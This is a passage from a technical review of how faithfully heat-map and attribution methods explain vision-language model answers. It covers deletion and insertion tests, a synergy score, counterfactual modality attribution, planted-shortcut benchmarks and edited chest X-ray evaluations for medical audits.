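Petsiuk and colleagues replaced deleted pixels with grey, and for insertion they started from a blurred image. An oval patch revealed on a plain background can look like a balloon to a classifier, and blur makes such mistakes less likely. For deletion, they found that blurring a small region had little effect, because a good classifier fills in the missing detail from its surroundings. Air appears black on a chest X-ray, so a black square over the lung could similarly be mistaken for a pneumothorax.

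These choices can change which method scores best. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites earlier work in which the ranking of six methods varied with the baseline. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter and colleagues (2026) treat the same scores for tumour images as complementary evidence of what a model relied on, not as definitive measures.

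*GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) tested heat maps for Qwen2.5-VL by removing image patches and recording the average log-probability of the words in the model's original reply. With up to 30% of the patches removed, Shen's own method had a deletion score of 0.617 (lower is better), compared with 0.723 for raw attention and 0.901 for attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers. Maps of human attention scored better than all three, at 0.589, although they contain no information about the model. A good deletion score is therefore evidence that the marked regions matter to the answer, but not that the map reflects anything inside the model.

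Shen also rescaled the results so that the fully blurred image scored 0 and the intact image scored 1. This can conceal how little the image mattered. If blurring the whole image lowers the log-probability by 0.02 in one case and by 2 in another, both appear as a fall from 1 to 0. *Saliency-R1* (2026) rescales in a similar way, with a blank image as the low end of the scale. Papers also differ on whether a high deletion score is good. *DEX-AR* (2026) measures perplexity, so a high score is good because perplexity rises as a reply becomes less probable.

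*Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) addresses a different problem with long replies. Many of their words follow from grammar and would be just as probable without the image. The paper compares each word's log-probability with and without the image, and scores only the words whose log-probability drops most when the image is removed. This removes much irrelevant text. But if a doctor's note alone made the word "pneumothorax" probable, the filter might remove that word too, and the auditor would learn nothing about the diagnosis.

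Until recently, few papers ran any test of this kind. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviewed studies from January 2020 to January 2024 that explained attention-based models, mostly multimodal ones. It counted 81 uses of an evaluation method in 52 studies. Most of these uses were qualitative. For example, researchers looked at a few explanations and judged whether they made sense. Only three studies carried out structured evaluations with people, and only 17.19% of the total combined objective and human-centred assessment. That percentage probably refers to uses of evaluation methods and not to papers, since no whole number out of 52 gives it.

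Some of the objective tests that the review groups under "faithfulness" instead measure plausibility, as Jacovi and Goldberg define it, because they score how closely a generated explanation matches one that a person wrote. Kibria and colleagues describe two studies that masked the image and the text in turn, but they found no objective measure of the interaction between modalities.

### When the text sustains the answer

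Deletion and insertion both assume that a model will change its answer when it loses the cause of that answer, but it may not if another part of the input is enough for the same answer. In the earlier example, where the film and the doctor's note were each enough for a "Yes", removing the whole film lowered P(Yes) only from 0.9 to 0.8. If P(Yes) for partly hidden films falls between those values, the scores of the best and worst heat maps can differ by at most 0.1 on either test. The same can happen within a film if the drain and the lung edge are each enough for a "Yes".

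Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, describe an extreme case of redundancy, in which a model is certain of its answer from either the image or the text alone. Hiding any part of the image doesn't change its confidence, so the deletion curve stays at 1.0, and even a heat map that marks exactly the right region gets the worst possible deletion score. The insertion curve also stays at 1.0, so even a random heat map gets a perfect insertion score. Insertion minus deletion is therefore zero for every heat map.

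Ky and colleagues use the example question "Is there a tennis racket?" and treat a box that people drew around the racket as the perfect explanation. Hiding the box hardly affected the model's confidence, so the box scored badly. They consider this unfair, but the bad score would be deserved if the model says "Yes" to every question of this form, because the box would then be plausible but not faithful. Such a model would produce a flat curve, and so would one that sees the racket but could also have guessed the answer. Asking about an object that isn't in the picture would help tell these models apart.

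### Image removal and text removal give different rankings

Ky and colleagues compared eight explanation methods and a random control on three open models: LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL-3.5-2B. (Their appendix instead lists the older InternVL2-2B as the version they downloaded.) They took the questions from three datasets, which they chose because the datasets' makers had tried to prevent models from answering from text alone. RePOPE's questions are about whether an object is present in a picture, while CVBench and MMStar have multiple-choice questions, for example about how many objects there are or how they are arranged.

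They scored each method by insertion minus deletion, once removing only image patches and once removing only words of the question. They replaced the removed patches with blurred ones and the removed words with padding tokens. They then compared the two rankings of the methods using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated.

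| Data | Kendall's tau | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | −0.06 | 0.92 |
| RePOPE | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| MMStar | 0.50 | 0.08 |

Nine items form 36 pairs, so the overall figure corresponds to 17 pairs in the same order and 19 in opposite orders. For LLaVA-1.5 on CVBench, attention rollout ranked second by image removal and last by text removal. An auditor who used only one ranking to choose a method could easily pick one that does poorly on the other.

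Ky and colleagues attribute the disagreement to redundancy between image and text, but their results don't establish this. They don't report how often the models could answer without the image. The rankings may also differ because a method is better at scoring patches than words. With only nine items, a test has little power to detect a moderate correlation.

The ranking of methods by image removal on Qwen2.5-VL is close to noise, because every method's average score lay between −0.005 and 0.008 on all three datasets. Shen found clear differences between methods on a larger version of the same model, but used free-form replies and rescaled scores.

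The random control also has a problem. On LLaVA-1.5 and RePOPE, it averaged −0.633 for text removal. A truly random order should average about zero, because the words left after a random deletion are a random selection, just like the words restored by a random insertion. Ky and colleagues do not explain the result, but the software may have reused the same random order on questions with nearly identical wording, so that it kept hiding words in the same positions.

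### The synergistic faithfulness score

As an alternative, Ky and colleagues propose synergistic faithfulness. Agarwal had used the name for a broader aim, that explanations should capture a model's predictive power when its modalities are combined. The new score applies the interaction formula from the previous section to the parts of the input that an explanation ranks highest. For each fraction k, it takes the top k of the image patches and the top k of the question's words and computes

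syn_del(k) = f(both hidden) − f(patches hidden) − f(words hidden) + f(nothing hidden)

syn_ins(k) = f(both shown) − f(only patches shown) − f(only words shown) + f(nothing shown)

where f is the probability of the answer. The score is the mean of the areas under the two curves as k goes from 0 to 1:

F_syn = ½ [ ∫ syn_del(k) dk + ∫ syn_ins(k) dk ]

With K steps, this takes 6K + 2 model runs per question. An exact calculation over every patch and word would need far too many runs.

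To validate the score, Ky and colleagues built a smaller problem with eight players, which has only 256 combinations and can be solved exactly. They treated the top patches as one player and the top words as another, and split the rest of the input into six more, each containing both patches and words. On 200 cases, F_syn had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the exact interaction between the top patches and the top words, and took 11 seconds per case, compared with 281 for the exact calculation.

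That is good evidence that F_syn measures interaction. Some agreement is expected, however, because the two terms in F_syn also carry two sevenths of the weight in the exact calculation. The validation does not test whether a higher score means a more faithful explanation. The correlation was nearly as high for random explanations (0.90) as for the others.

The table shows the average scores over all models and datasets, with standard deviations.

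| Method | How it scores the input | F_syn |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | Passes the answer's score back through the layers | 0.102 ± 0.13 |
| Rollout | Combines attention weights across layers | 0.101 ± 0.14 |
| Grad×Rollout | Does the same, with gradients as weights | 0.099 ± 0.13 |
| Input×Gradient | Multiplies each input value by its gradient | 0.090 ± 0.12 |
| Integrated Gradients | Adds up gradients between a blank input and the real one | 0.089 ± 0.12 |
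| GradCAM | Weights internal features by gradients | 0.084 ± 0.11 |
| LLaVA-CAM | Adds smoothing to the GradCAM procedure | 0.081 ± 0.11 |
| TAM | Maps the activations behind each generated word | 0.081 ± 0.11 |
| Random | Ranks patches and words at random | 0.073 ± 0.10 |

Ky and colleagues conclude that attention-based methods are the most faithful and that two methods designed for VLMs, LLaVA-CAM and TAM, barely improve on chance. After adjusting for model, dataset and question, they estimate that AttnLRP scores 0.029 above random (p < 0.001). The difference is statistically clear because the datasets are large, but it is less than a quarter of the standard deviation between cases, so auditors can infer little from it about any single answer. The top method also varied by dataset, with Grad×Rollout leading on CVBench and MMStar and AttnLRP on RePOPE.

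The ranking also depends on how each method is implemented. Ky and colleagues left out a step that AttnLRP's developers recommend for image layers, because it caused numerical errors. They also approximated Integrated Gradients with only five integration steps.

A random explanation scores 72% as high as the best method because the formula fixes both ends of the curves. Both curves are at zero when k is 0, and both equal the interaction between the whole image and the whole question when k is 1, whatever the explanation. Methods can differ only in the path between these points, so the score depends heavily on the model and the question. On MMStar, random explanations scored 0.172 with InternVL, while the best method reached only 0.079 with Qwen2.5-VL and 0.072 with LLaVA-1.5. A higher score on one model therefore doesn't show an auditor that its explanations are better.

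Ky and colleagues suspect that the methods built for VLMs mark whatever is visually prominent. When a model was asked how many scarves were in a picture, TAM and LLaVA-CAM highlighted a bright red mat. These maps could be faithful even though they look wrong, because the mat may have influenced the model's answer. Judging them by the scarf's location would bring back the human standard that removal tests were meant to avoid.

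### When a correct explanation scores below a random one

The formula runs into trouble with the redundancy that motivated it. Suppose an input has four patches and four words, and only one patch and one word carry evidence for the answer. If either is enough, f is 1 when at least one of them is visible and 0 when both are hidden. A correct explanation ranks this patch and this word first, so at the first step

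syn_del = 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1

syn_ins = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1

Both curves stay at −1 after that. If the model instead needs the patch and the word together, the same explanation gives +1 at each step. The table shows the final scores for three explanations, calculated with straight lines between the points as before.

| Explanation | F_syn if both are needed | F_syn if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
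| Ranks the decisive patch and word first | +0.88 | −0.88 |
| Ranks at random (average) | +0.34 | −0.34 |
| Ranks the decisive patch and word last | +0.13 | −0.13 |

When image and text provide redundant evidence, F_syn ranks the correct explanation last and the most misleading one first. The appendices don't address this case. Ky and colleagues state that an explanation scores highly if and only if it finds features that are synergistic across modalities. That describes the score well, and it means that F_syn measures synergy rather than faithfulness. An explanation can be faithful to a model that uses image and text redundantly, or to one that uses only the image. For an image-only model, the interaction is zero and every explanation gets the same score.

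F_syn may still be useful for comparing methods on the same model, using questions known to need both modalities. Medical audits will often not meet these conditions, because films and notes repeat the same information and an auditor may ask the same question about every film. Ky and colleagues excluded fixed prompts such as "Describe this image" because such prompts make scoring the words trivial.

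One quantity in the formula, f(both hidden), does better on the toy example when used alone. The auditor hides the top patches and the top words together and computes the deletion area, where lower is better. The correct explanation scores 0.13 whether the model needs both pieces of evidence or just one. A random explanation averages 0.34 when both are needed and 0.66 when either is enough, and the most misleading explanation scores 0.88 in both cases, so the three are ranked correctly each time. Baniecki and colleagues already use deletion and insertion curves over image and text tokens together, for models that score how well a picture matches a caption.

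Joint deletion still depends on baselines, and an auditor would have to remove words from the clinical note while leaving the question readable. It also does not show whether the answer depended on the image or the text, so the separate curves for each are still necessary. Checking whether joint deletion favours correct explanations in realistic cases requires data with known answers, which *GridVQA-X* aims to supply.

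## Tests in which the correct explanation is known in advance

Researchers can test whether joint deletion, or any other score, rates correct explanations higher only if they know which explanation is correct. They don't know this for ordinary images, because the correct explanation depends on what the model learned. They therefore build tasks in which only one input can determine the answer, or train models to depend on a feature they have planted, and check whether an explanation identifies that input or feature.

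### Making sure of the answer

Controlling the data does not guarantee that the correct explanation is known, because the model may still learn to use something other than the intended features. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) puts circles, squares and triangles on crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books and assumes that a classifier will rely on the shapes. Wenderoth and colleagues avoided this kind of assumption in one test of InterSHAP by replacing the trained network with the exact rule that generated the labels. InterSHAP then measured 0% interaction when one modality held all the information, and 99.7% when the information was present only in the combination of modalities. They gave no correct value for data in which both modalities hold the same information, because a network could use either one or both.

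A third option is to train a model and then test what it learned. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, pasted a hospital tag onto hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so that a network could use the tag to estimate bone age. They counted a network as dependent on the tag if adding the tag to other X-rays moved more than 85% of them into the pre-puberty class, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%.

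Heat maps from the networks that relied on the tag resembled the correct map, which marks only the tag, with average similarities of 0.65 to 0.81 (1 means identical). But maps from the normal networks also marked the tag, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61, although those networks ignored it, so an auditor could easily have raised a false alarm. When the planted feature was a blurred background, no method revealed it reliably. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that explanations can confirm a visible shortcut that someone already suspects, but are ineffective for finding an unknown one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues in response that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts.

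Sometimes the correct contribution is zero, because a test that nobody performed gives no information about the patient. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, hid up to four kinds of test result, such as brain scans, from models that predict dementia. These models take measurements rather than images and text, but the same principle applies to VLMs. Depending on how the models handled the gaps, the missing tests still received 12% to 23% of the total contribution. One way of filling the gaps gave exactly zero, but only because the filler was identical to the baseline of the Shapley values. With another baseline, it gave 18%.

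The correct attribution for the filler may not be zero, because the filler is a real input and can change the prediction. A method that gives it credit may therefore describe the model correctly while misleading a doctor about the patient.

### How Counterfactual Modality Attribution works

Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, combine a modality score with edits that an auditor can inspect. Their method, Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA), explains a classifier's answer in four steps:

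1. Search for edits that change the answer. One generative model proposes changes to the image, and another proposes new lines or sentences for the text. CMA favours candidates that make the original answer less probable. It accepts one if the answer changes and stays changed after the software has several times added noise to the edited image and removed it again.
2. Score the four combinations of original and edited inputs. The score is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the original answer.
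3. Split the difference between the original pair and the edited pair into an image effect, a text effect and an interaction. This is the two-player decomposition that InterSHAP also uses, with the edited inputs as the baseline.
4. Compare these three signed numbers with those of a reference population, and flag the input for review if they are unusual.

In one illustration, a model labels a chest X-ray "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) although the accompanying report rules it out. CMA attributes 86.8% of the answer to the image, 12% to the text and 1.2% to their interaction, which is unusual for that model. Erasing a tube from the X-ray changes the answer to pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). An auditor learns more from this change than from the 86.8% image share, because a high image share would also be normal if the model had recognised a collapsed lung.

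The result depends on which edits the search finds. CMA uses the classifier's scores to propose and select text edits, but only to select image edits, and Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that this can affect the outcome. The search can also fail, though on chest X-rays the edits changed the answer for 98.5% of inputs. If no edit passes, CMA keeps the one that lowered the score most and marks the search as unsuccessful. The three effects still add up exactly, so the percentages alone don't show that the search failed.

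### Results on known modalities and planted shortcuts

Hasić and colleagues built their classifiers by adding a small network to Gemma-3-4B, an open VLM from Google. The first test paired an image of a handwritten digit with a text record containing an independently chosen number. They trained one classifier to identify the digit in the image and another to identify the number in the text, so the first should rely mainly on the image and the second mainly on the text.

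They then planted three shortcuts in other training data:

- In 2% of the digit examples, a 3 × 3 pixel marker in the corner indicated the digit 0.
- In another 2%, a line in the text naming a site gave away the label.
- In 6% of 2,182 chest X-ray studies from the OpenI collection, a hospital marker burned into the film indicated "abnormal".

To confirm that the classifiers had learned these shortcuts, the researchers made each shortcut conflict with the rest of the evidence. The classifiers followed the corner marker in 83% of cases, the site line in 77% and the hospital marker in 97%. The evaluation included only the cases in which the classifier followed the shortcut.

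The table compares CMA with six other methods. The first two columns give the percentage of 100 inputs for which a method ranked the correct modality first. AUROC, another name for AUC, measures how well unusual profiles separate shortcut cases from clean ones, and guessing would score 0.5. Overlap is the area shared by the marked region and the planted image marker, divided by the total area they cover together.

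| Method | Digit classifier (image) | Number classifier (text) | AUROC, digits | AUROC, X-rays | Overlap, digits | Overlap, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA | 100 | 100 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| InterSHAP | 100 | 100 | 0.985 | 1.000 | – | – |
| EAGLE | 67.7 | 93.7 | 0.808 | 0.995 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| KernelSHAP | 99.7 | 40.0 | 0.774 | 0.655 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Input×Gradient | 94.3 | 12.0 | 0.713 | 0.460 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
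| MultiViz | 57.3 | 100 | 0.681 | 0.675 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| MM-SHAP | 28.0 | 97.0 | 0.438 | 0.360 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

MM-SHAP gave the text an average share of 55% in the classifier that only had to read the digit. A majority text share from MM-SHAP is therefore poor evidence that a model answered from the text. This caveat applies to the high text shares that Parcalabescu and Frank measured. Input×Gradient has the opposite fault, favouring the image in both classifiers.

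InterSHAP detects the shortcuts about as well as CMA. The two methods use the same decomposition with different baselines, so CMA's generated edits probably contribute little to detection. The edits are useful for showing where the shortcut is, which InterSHAP doesn't do.

The detection figures come from very few cases. Each X-ray group started with 10 films and each digit group with 15 inputs. Hasić and colleagues then removed shortcut cases in which the classifier had not followed the shortcut. When they set the threshold to flag roughly the most unusual tenth, CMA flagged every image shortcut, 73.8% of the text shortcuts and no clean inputs. But even with a true false alarm rate of 10%, ten clean films would produce no false alarms about a third of the time.

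The X-ray test was also easy. On clean films, the text supplied 72% of the attribution on average, and the hospital marker raised the image's share from 19% to 78%. A shortcut in the reports might have gone unnoticed, because the model already relied mostly on text. The same could happen with a model that diagnoses pneumothorax mainly from the film, since switching from relying on the lung to relying on a chest drain need not change the image's share.

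Hasić and colleagues also ran CMA on a model that generates its own answers, Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, through a commercial interface that returned answer probabilities. They used 47 dermatology cases, each with a photograph, a description and five possible answers. The text's average share rose from 29.8% in the cases with the shortest descriptions to 52.7% in those with the longest, while the image's fell from 41.8% to 16.1%. Nobody knows the correct shares for these cases, so the experiment does not confirm the researchers' claim that CMA correctly measured a shift towards text. A longer description also gives the search more text to edit, which could raise the text's share by itself. The experiment shows that the method works without access to weights. On the researchers' own hardware, generating the edits took 45 to 71 seconds per input, which is fast enough for an audit but probably too slow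 for checking every answer in a clinic.

### GridVQA-X

Finding the dominant modality helps little when a question requires both. *GridVQA-X* tests whether explanations identify the right objects for such questions. Its pictures show coloured shapes on a grid, with questions such as "How many red squares are left of the blue circle?" The correct explanation is the red squares to the left of the blue circle (the targets) and the circle itself (the anchor). Harder questions have two or three anchors.

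The data come in two versions. In one, some red squares are on the wrong side of the circle, so a model must take position into account. In the other, every red square is on the correct side, so a model can just count red squares. The researchers trained the same kind of model, MDETR, on each version. The model trained on the first version answered almost every question correctly. The model trained on the second was perfect on its own data but scored 49% on the first version, and only 8% on one set of two-anchor questions. It still correctly answered every question that doesn't involve position, which is good evidence that ignoring position was its only fault.

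The researchers then compared three methods that produce heat maps. The table gives approximate averages over all question types for grids with few objects. "Weight" is the fraction of the map's total that falls on the correct objects, and "overlap" is defined as before.

| Method | Weight, position model | Weight, shortcut model | Overlap, position model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiSHAP | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
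| MultiViz | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| DIME | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

*GridVQA-X* concludes that none of the methods can tell the two models apart, and that MultiSHAP even favours the shortcut model. The claim about MultiSHAP is doubtful because these figures score each model on its own version of the data. MultiSHAP tends to mark every red square, including those on the wrong side. The shortcut version has no red squares on the wrong side, so such a map would score higher there even if the model were the same. Marking the red squares is also correct for a model that counts red squares.

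The correct explanations are less certain than the paper's phrase "mathematically guaranteed" suggests. The proof assumes that changing any object other than the targets and anchors leaves the answer the same. That holds for deleting a red square on the wrong side, but not for moving it to the correct side. A model that takes position into account presumably has to check where each red square is, so a map that marks them all is not clearly wrong. When the correct answer is "No, there is no red square on the left", there is no target to mark. MultiViz's overlap of 0.05 is harder to explain by these problems, since a model with near-perfect accuracy must have used the objects.

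*GridVQA-X* also tests two measures of interaction, InterSHAP and EMAP, which compares a model with a version of it in which the image and text effects add up. The paper predicts that interaction will rise with the number of anchors, but from one anchor to three, InterSHAP fell from 0.921 to 0.629 and EMAP from 0.821 to 0.673. However, the definition of interaction doesn't require it to grow with each extra anchor. EMAP also attributed about 60% of the shortcut model's predictive power to interaction. The paper calls this a hallucination, but counting red squares requires both modalities, because the text names the shape and the picture shows how many there are. The results show only that a high interaction score doesn't mean that a model combined image and text in the right way.

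The correct explanation is known in advance only for small models trained for these tests. General VLMs do badly on the same questions. Qwen3-VL-30B, for example, got 20% right on one set of one-anchor counting questions, so the correct explanation of the task does not explain the model's answers.

### From planted shortcuts to real audits

A corner marker is small, separate from the evidence and either present or absent. Natural shortcuts often have none of these properties. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) identifies two main ones in breast MRI data: the scanner's magnetic field strength, which affects the whole image, and the image's orientation. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) notes that networks can identify a patient's sex from a brain scan, although clinicians generally cannot. A method that finds a burned-in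 hospital marker may miss shortcuts like these, and the blurred backgrounds in the bone-age experiment suggest that it will. Chest drains are visible, but they are often too close to the collapsed lung for a heat map to separate the two.

Whether CMA flags a shortcut depends as much on how common the shortcut is in the reference population as on how it looks. CMA measures how unusual an input is by its distance from the 25th most similar case in that population. The reference populations contained only four examples of each shortcut, so an input with a shortcut could not have 25 close matches that shared it. With more than 25 examples, it could, and the shortcut would look normal. Most of the pneumothorax films in Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' test set showed a drain. If an auditor built a reference population from such films, CMA might pass the patients with drains and flag those without.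 The flags would be useful only if the auditor realised that the missing drain was the reason for them.

Delzer and Bender (2026) report in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that clustering heat maps to find groups of similar decisions works poorly when very few examples lack the shortcut.

Achara and colleagues compare the audited model with two others instead of using its own behavior as the standard. They train one on data balanced for a suspected factor, such as sex, and the other to predict that factor. They rank image regions by average importance for each model and test whether the audited model's ranking resembles that of the model trained to predict the factor. This can reveal a shortcut that affects most of the data, but the auditor has to suspect the factor beforehand and have suitable training data. The evidence is also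 correlational and depends on heat maps that may themselves be unfaithful.

A model may be right to rely mainly on one modality, so correctly identifying the dominant modality does not establish a fault. If the X-ray shows a collapsed lung and the note was written before the lung collapsed, the image should dominate. Hasić and colleagues therefore use unusual profiles only to choose cases for review, and warn that legitimate inputs can look unusual too.

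An auditor can therefore learn more from a method's failure in these tests than from its success. MM-SHAP gave more weight to the text in a classifier whose label depended on the image, which is a good reason not to rely on its results elsewhere. CMA's success with a hospital marker supports using it to look for other small, rare and visible marks, but is weak evidence that it would work for drains. An auditor with access to the weights could train a copy of the audited model on films with a planted marker and check whether the explanation method finds it. That would at least test the method on the right kind of model and image. MedGround-Bench comes closer to the clinical question by using edited chest X-rays.

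## Testing heat maps against edited chest X-rays

RetinaVLM, a model that writes reports on retinal scans, is an example of how developers choose heat maps in practice. In *Specialized curricula for training vision language models in retinal image analysis*, Holland, Taylor and colleagues (2025) first tried the attention weights of RetinaVLM's language model and found that they gave no meaningful maps. They then switched to Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, and applied it to one passage of a report at a time, so each map corresponds to a phrase such as "large subretinal fluid".

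Holland and colleagues tested RetinaVLM's reports much more thoroughly than its heat maps. Two senior ophthalmologists rated 84 reports, a third of them by RetinaVLM, without knowing who or what had written each one. The researchers looked at examples of the maps and judged that the model attended to relevant regions. They report no test of whether hiding a highlighted region makes the phrase about it less probable.

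Choosing an explanation method because its maps look relevant favors plausibility. An attention map that looks meaningless may be a bad explanation, or it may correctly show that the model uses information spread across the image. RetinaVLM's image encoder turns a scan of 192 × 192 pixels into a 6 × 6 grid, and each square of the grid can carry information from an area 336 pixels wide, which is wider than the scan itself. If a map comes from this grid, a bright square over a pocket of fluid doesn't necessarily mean that the information came from there. Babadi and Karimipour (2026) also found, in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, that heat maps of CLIP-type models, which match images to text, can be altered while the answer stays the same.

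Measuring how well maps agree with regions marked by radiologists is more systematic than looking at examples, but it still tests plausibility. *XBench* (Luo, Shu and colleagues, 2025) measured this agreement for seven CLIP-type models on 12,601 chest X-ray cases. With the best model, the brightest point of the map fell inside the radiologist's region in 84% of pneumonia cases but only 6% of pneumothorax cases. The maps may have misrepresented what the model used, or the model may have used something other than the pneumothorax, such as a chest drain. The thin rim of air in a pneumothorax is also a small target. Agreement with radiologists can't distinguish between these explanations.

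### Keeping only the films where the finding mattered

Xiong and colleagues try to separate them by editing the X-rays. They took 6,170 annotated findings from three public collections of chest X-rays: 1,405 from ImaGenome, 2,108 from VinDr-CXR and 2,657 from PadChest-GR. One or more boxes mark the location of each finding. They turned each finding into a question of the form "Is there evidence of [finding] in the image?" Because they used only findings that are present, the correct answer is always "Yes".

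They put the questions to six open models: two each from the Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and MedGemma families. They kept a question for a given model only if it passed three filters:

1. The model answers correctly.
2. The answer changes when an editing program redraws the area inside the box without the finding.
3. The answer stays the same when the program redraws everything outside the box. The program does this twice, once with an instruction to show no such finding and once with an instruction to show no abnormality at all.

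A model that answers "Yes" to every question passes the first filter but fails the second, and a model that changes its answer after any edit fails the third.

The models answered each question once directly and once after step-by-step reasoning. The filters left 1,880 cases for direct answers and 2,060 for reasoning. These 3,940 cases, called MedGround-Bench, are about 5% of all combinations of question, model and answering mode. Gemma3-4B answered 92% of the ImaGenome questions correctly when it reasoned first, but only 4.6% passed all three filters. Some of the others may have been filtered out because the edit failed or because the film showed enough evidence elsewhere. Even so, the gap is a good reason not to assume that a model used the finding just because it answered correctly.

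The editing program is RadEdit, a generative model that Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) trained on 487,680 chest X-rays. Its user can specify both an area to change and an area to keep, so it can produce one of the two counterfactuals that the chest drain problem calls for, a healthy lung with the drain left in place. Such X-rays made up only 1% of the collection that Pérez-García and colleagues used, so they created 628 by editing.

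A classifier trained on that collection correctly classified 93.3% of real test films but only 17.9% of the edited ones, which suggests that it had learned to detect drains. The accuracy of a second classifier, also trained to outline drains and collapsed lungs, fell only from 93.7% to 81.7%. If flaws in the edits had caused the first classifier's errors, the second classifier's accuracy should have fallen further.

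### Scores of the existing methods

Xiong and colleagues tested 11 existing methods and their own, MedFocus. To compare a heat map with the reference boxes, they kept the brightest tenth of its non-zero pixels and drew a box around each cluster. The table gives the average percentage overlap (defined in the previous section) for direct answers.

| Method | How it finds the region | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
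|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedFocus | Blacks out anatomical regions | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | Weights attention by gradients | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| Prompting + MedSAM | Asks the model to name the region, then outlines it | 37.6 | 8.3 | 21.8 |
| Grad-CAM | Weights internal features by gradients | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| Occlusion | Hides one small patch at a time | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
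| RISE | Hides random sets of patches | 19.2 | 10.1 | 16.8 |
| Attention head | Uses the weights of one attention component | 15.9 | 6.9 | 14.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | Adds up gradients from a blank image to the real one | 11.7 | 9.4 | 13.1 |
| Attention rollout | Combines attention across layers | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2.8 |

Gradient-weighted attention seems to come second on two of the datasets, but it does so by marking almost everything. Its recall, the share of the reference box that it marked, was 99.9% on ImaGenome and 100% on the other two. Its precision, the share of the marked area that lay inside the reference box, was almost identical to its overlap (39.25% and 39.24% on ImaGenome). This follows from the definition of overlap:

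overlap = shared area / (marked area + reference area − shared area)

When the marked area contains the whole reference box, the shared area equals the reference area. The two then cancel in the denominator of intersection over union, leaving shared area / marked area, which is precision. It would be hard for a method to contain every reference box, wherever the finding lies, without marking nearly the whole film.

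Its scores are therefore roughly what an auditor would get by drawing a box around the entire X-ray. On ImaGenome and PadChest-GR, all ten other existing methods did worse. On VinDr-CXR, where the reference boxes are much smaller, five of the ten did better. Xiong and colleagues conclude that none of the 11 reliably finds the evidence behind a model's answer. This result is damaging because the filters had already removed most X-rays on which the model might have relied on something other than the evidence in the reference boxes.

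The scoring makes some methods look worse than they are. If a reference box fills 39% of a film, the brightest tenth of the heat map's pixels can cover only about a quarter of the box, unless drawing boxes around the clusters enlarges the marked area. Xiong and colleagues also ran a comparison with cut-offs tuned for each method and model, which loosens this limit. Occlusion's precision was 60% on ImaGenome, meaning most of what it marked was in the right place, and was higher than MedFocus's on the other two datasets. Precision may be more important than overlap to an auditor who wants to know whether a marked spot mattered.

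The table gives some support to choosing Grad-CAM over attention for RetinaVLM, but Grad-CAM does not beat attention on every model. On a seventh model, Lingshu-7B, Grad-CAM's overlap on ImaGenome was 8.9%, slightly below the 10.0% for an attention head. Rankings also differ between tests. Attention rollout came second in Ky and colleagues' comparison by synergistic faithfulness, but on these X-rays it did worse than the other methods in the table.

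### How MedFocus works

MedFocus scores parts of the body instead of pixels:

1. Find 11 anatomical regions, such as the left lung and the outline of the heart, by matching the film to a healthy reference film on which they are already marked. The matching procedure, unbalanced optimal transport, looks for the least costly way to move the brightness of one film into the pattern of the other. It lets some brightness appear or vanish, because disease changes how much of a film is light or dark. A segmentation model called MedSAM then refines the outlines.
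2. Black out a rectangle around each region in turn, and around four pairs of regions, such as both lungs.
3. Give the model its original reply again with each altered film, and measure how much less probable the reply has become.
4. Report the region or pair with the largest fall.

For a region c and a reply made up of tokens y_1, y_2 and so on, the fall is

Δ_c = Σ_t max(0, log p(y_t | original film) − log p(y_t | film without c))

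where each probability also depends on the question and the earlier tokens of the reply. Suppose the reply is "Yes" with a probability of 0.9. If blacking out the left lung lowers this to 0.3, Δ is log(0.9/0.3), or 1.10. If blacking out the heart lowers it to 0.8, Δ is 0.12. MedFocus reports the left lung.

Taking exp(−Δ) turns the fall back into a ratio of probabilities, here 0.33 for the lung and 0.89 for the heart. If no region brings the ratio below 0.75, MedFocus draws a box around the whole film. An auditor would want to know that no region mattered enough, but the overlap score doesn't show this, because it gives the box the same credit as a method that marks everything.

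In the ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, the standard version had an average overlap of 37.8%. Leaving out MedSAM lowered this to 36.2%, and using a general object detector to find the regions lowered it to 30.0%. Blacking out the exact shape of a region instead of a rectangle gave 33.8%. Using RadEdit to replace the region with healthy tissue gave 32.3%.

Black rectangles did better than realistic edits, which is surprising because a model may react to the rectangle itself. Xiong and colleagues checked this by blacking out a rectangle of the same size elsewhere on the film. The probability of the original answer then averaged 0.57, compared with 0.22 when they blacked out the region MedFocus had selected. The location clearly matters, but the comparison favours MedFocus because it selects the region with the largest fall in probability. The average of 0.57 also suggests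 that a black rectangle in the wrong place often disturbs the answer.

### Step-by-step reasoning

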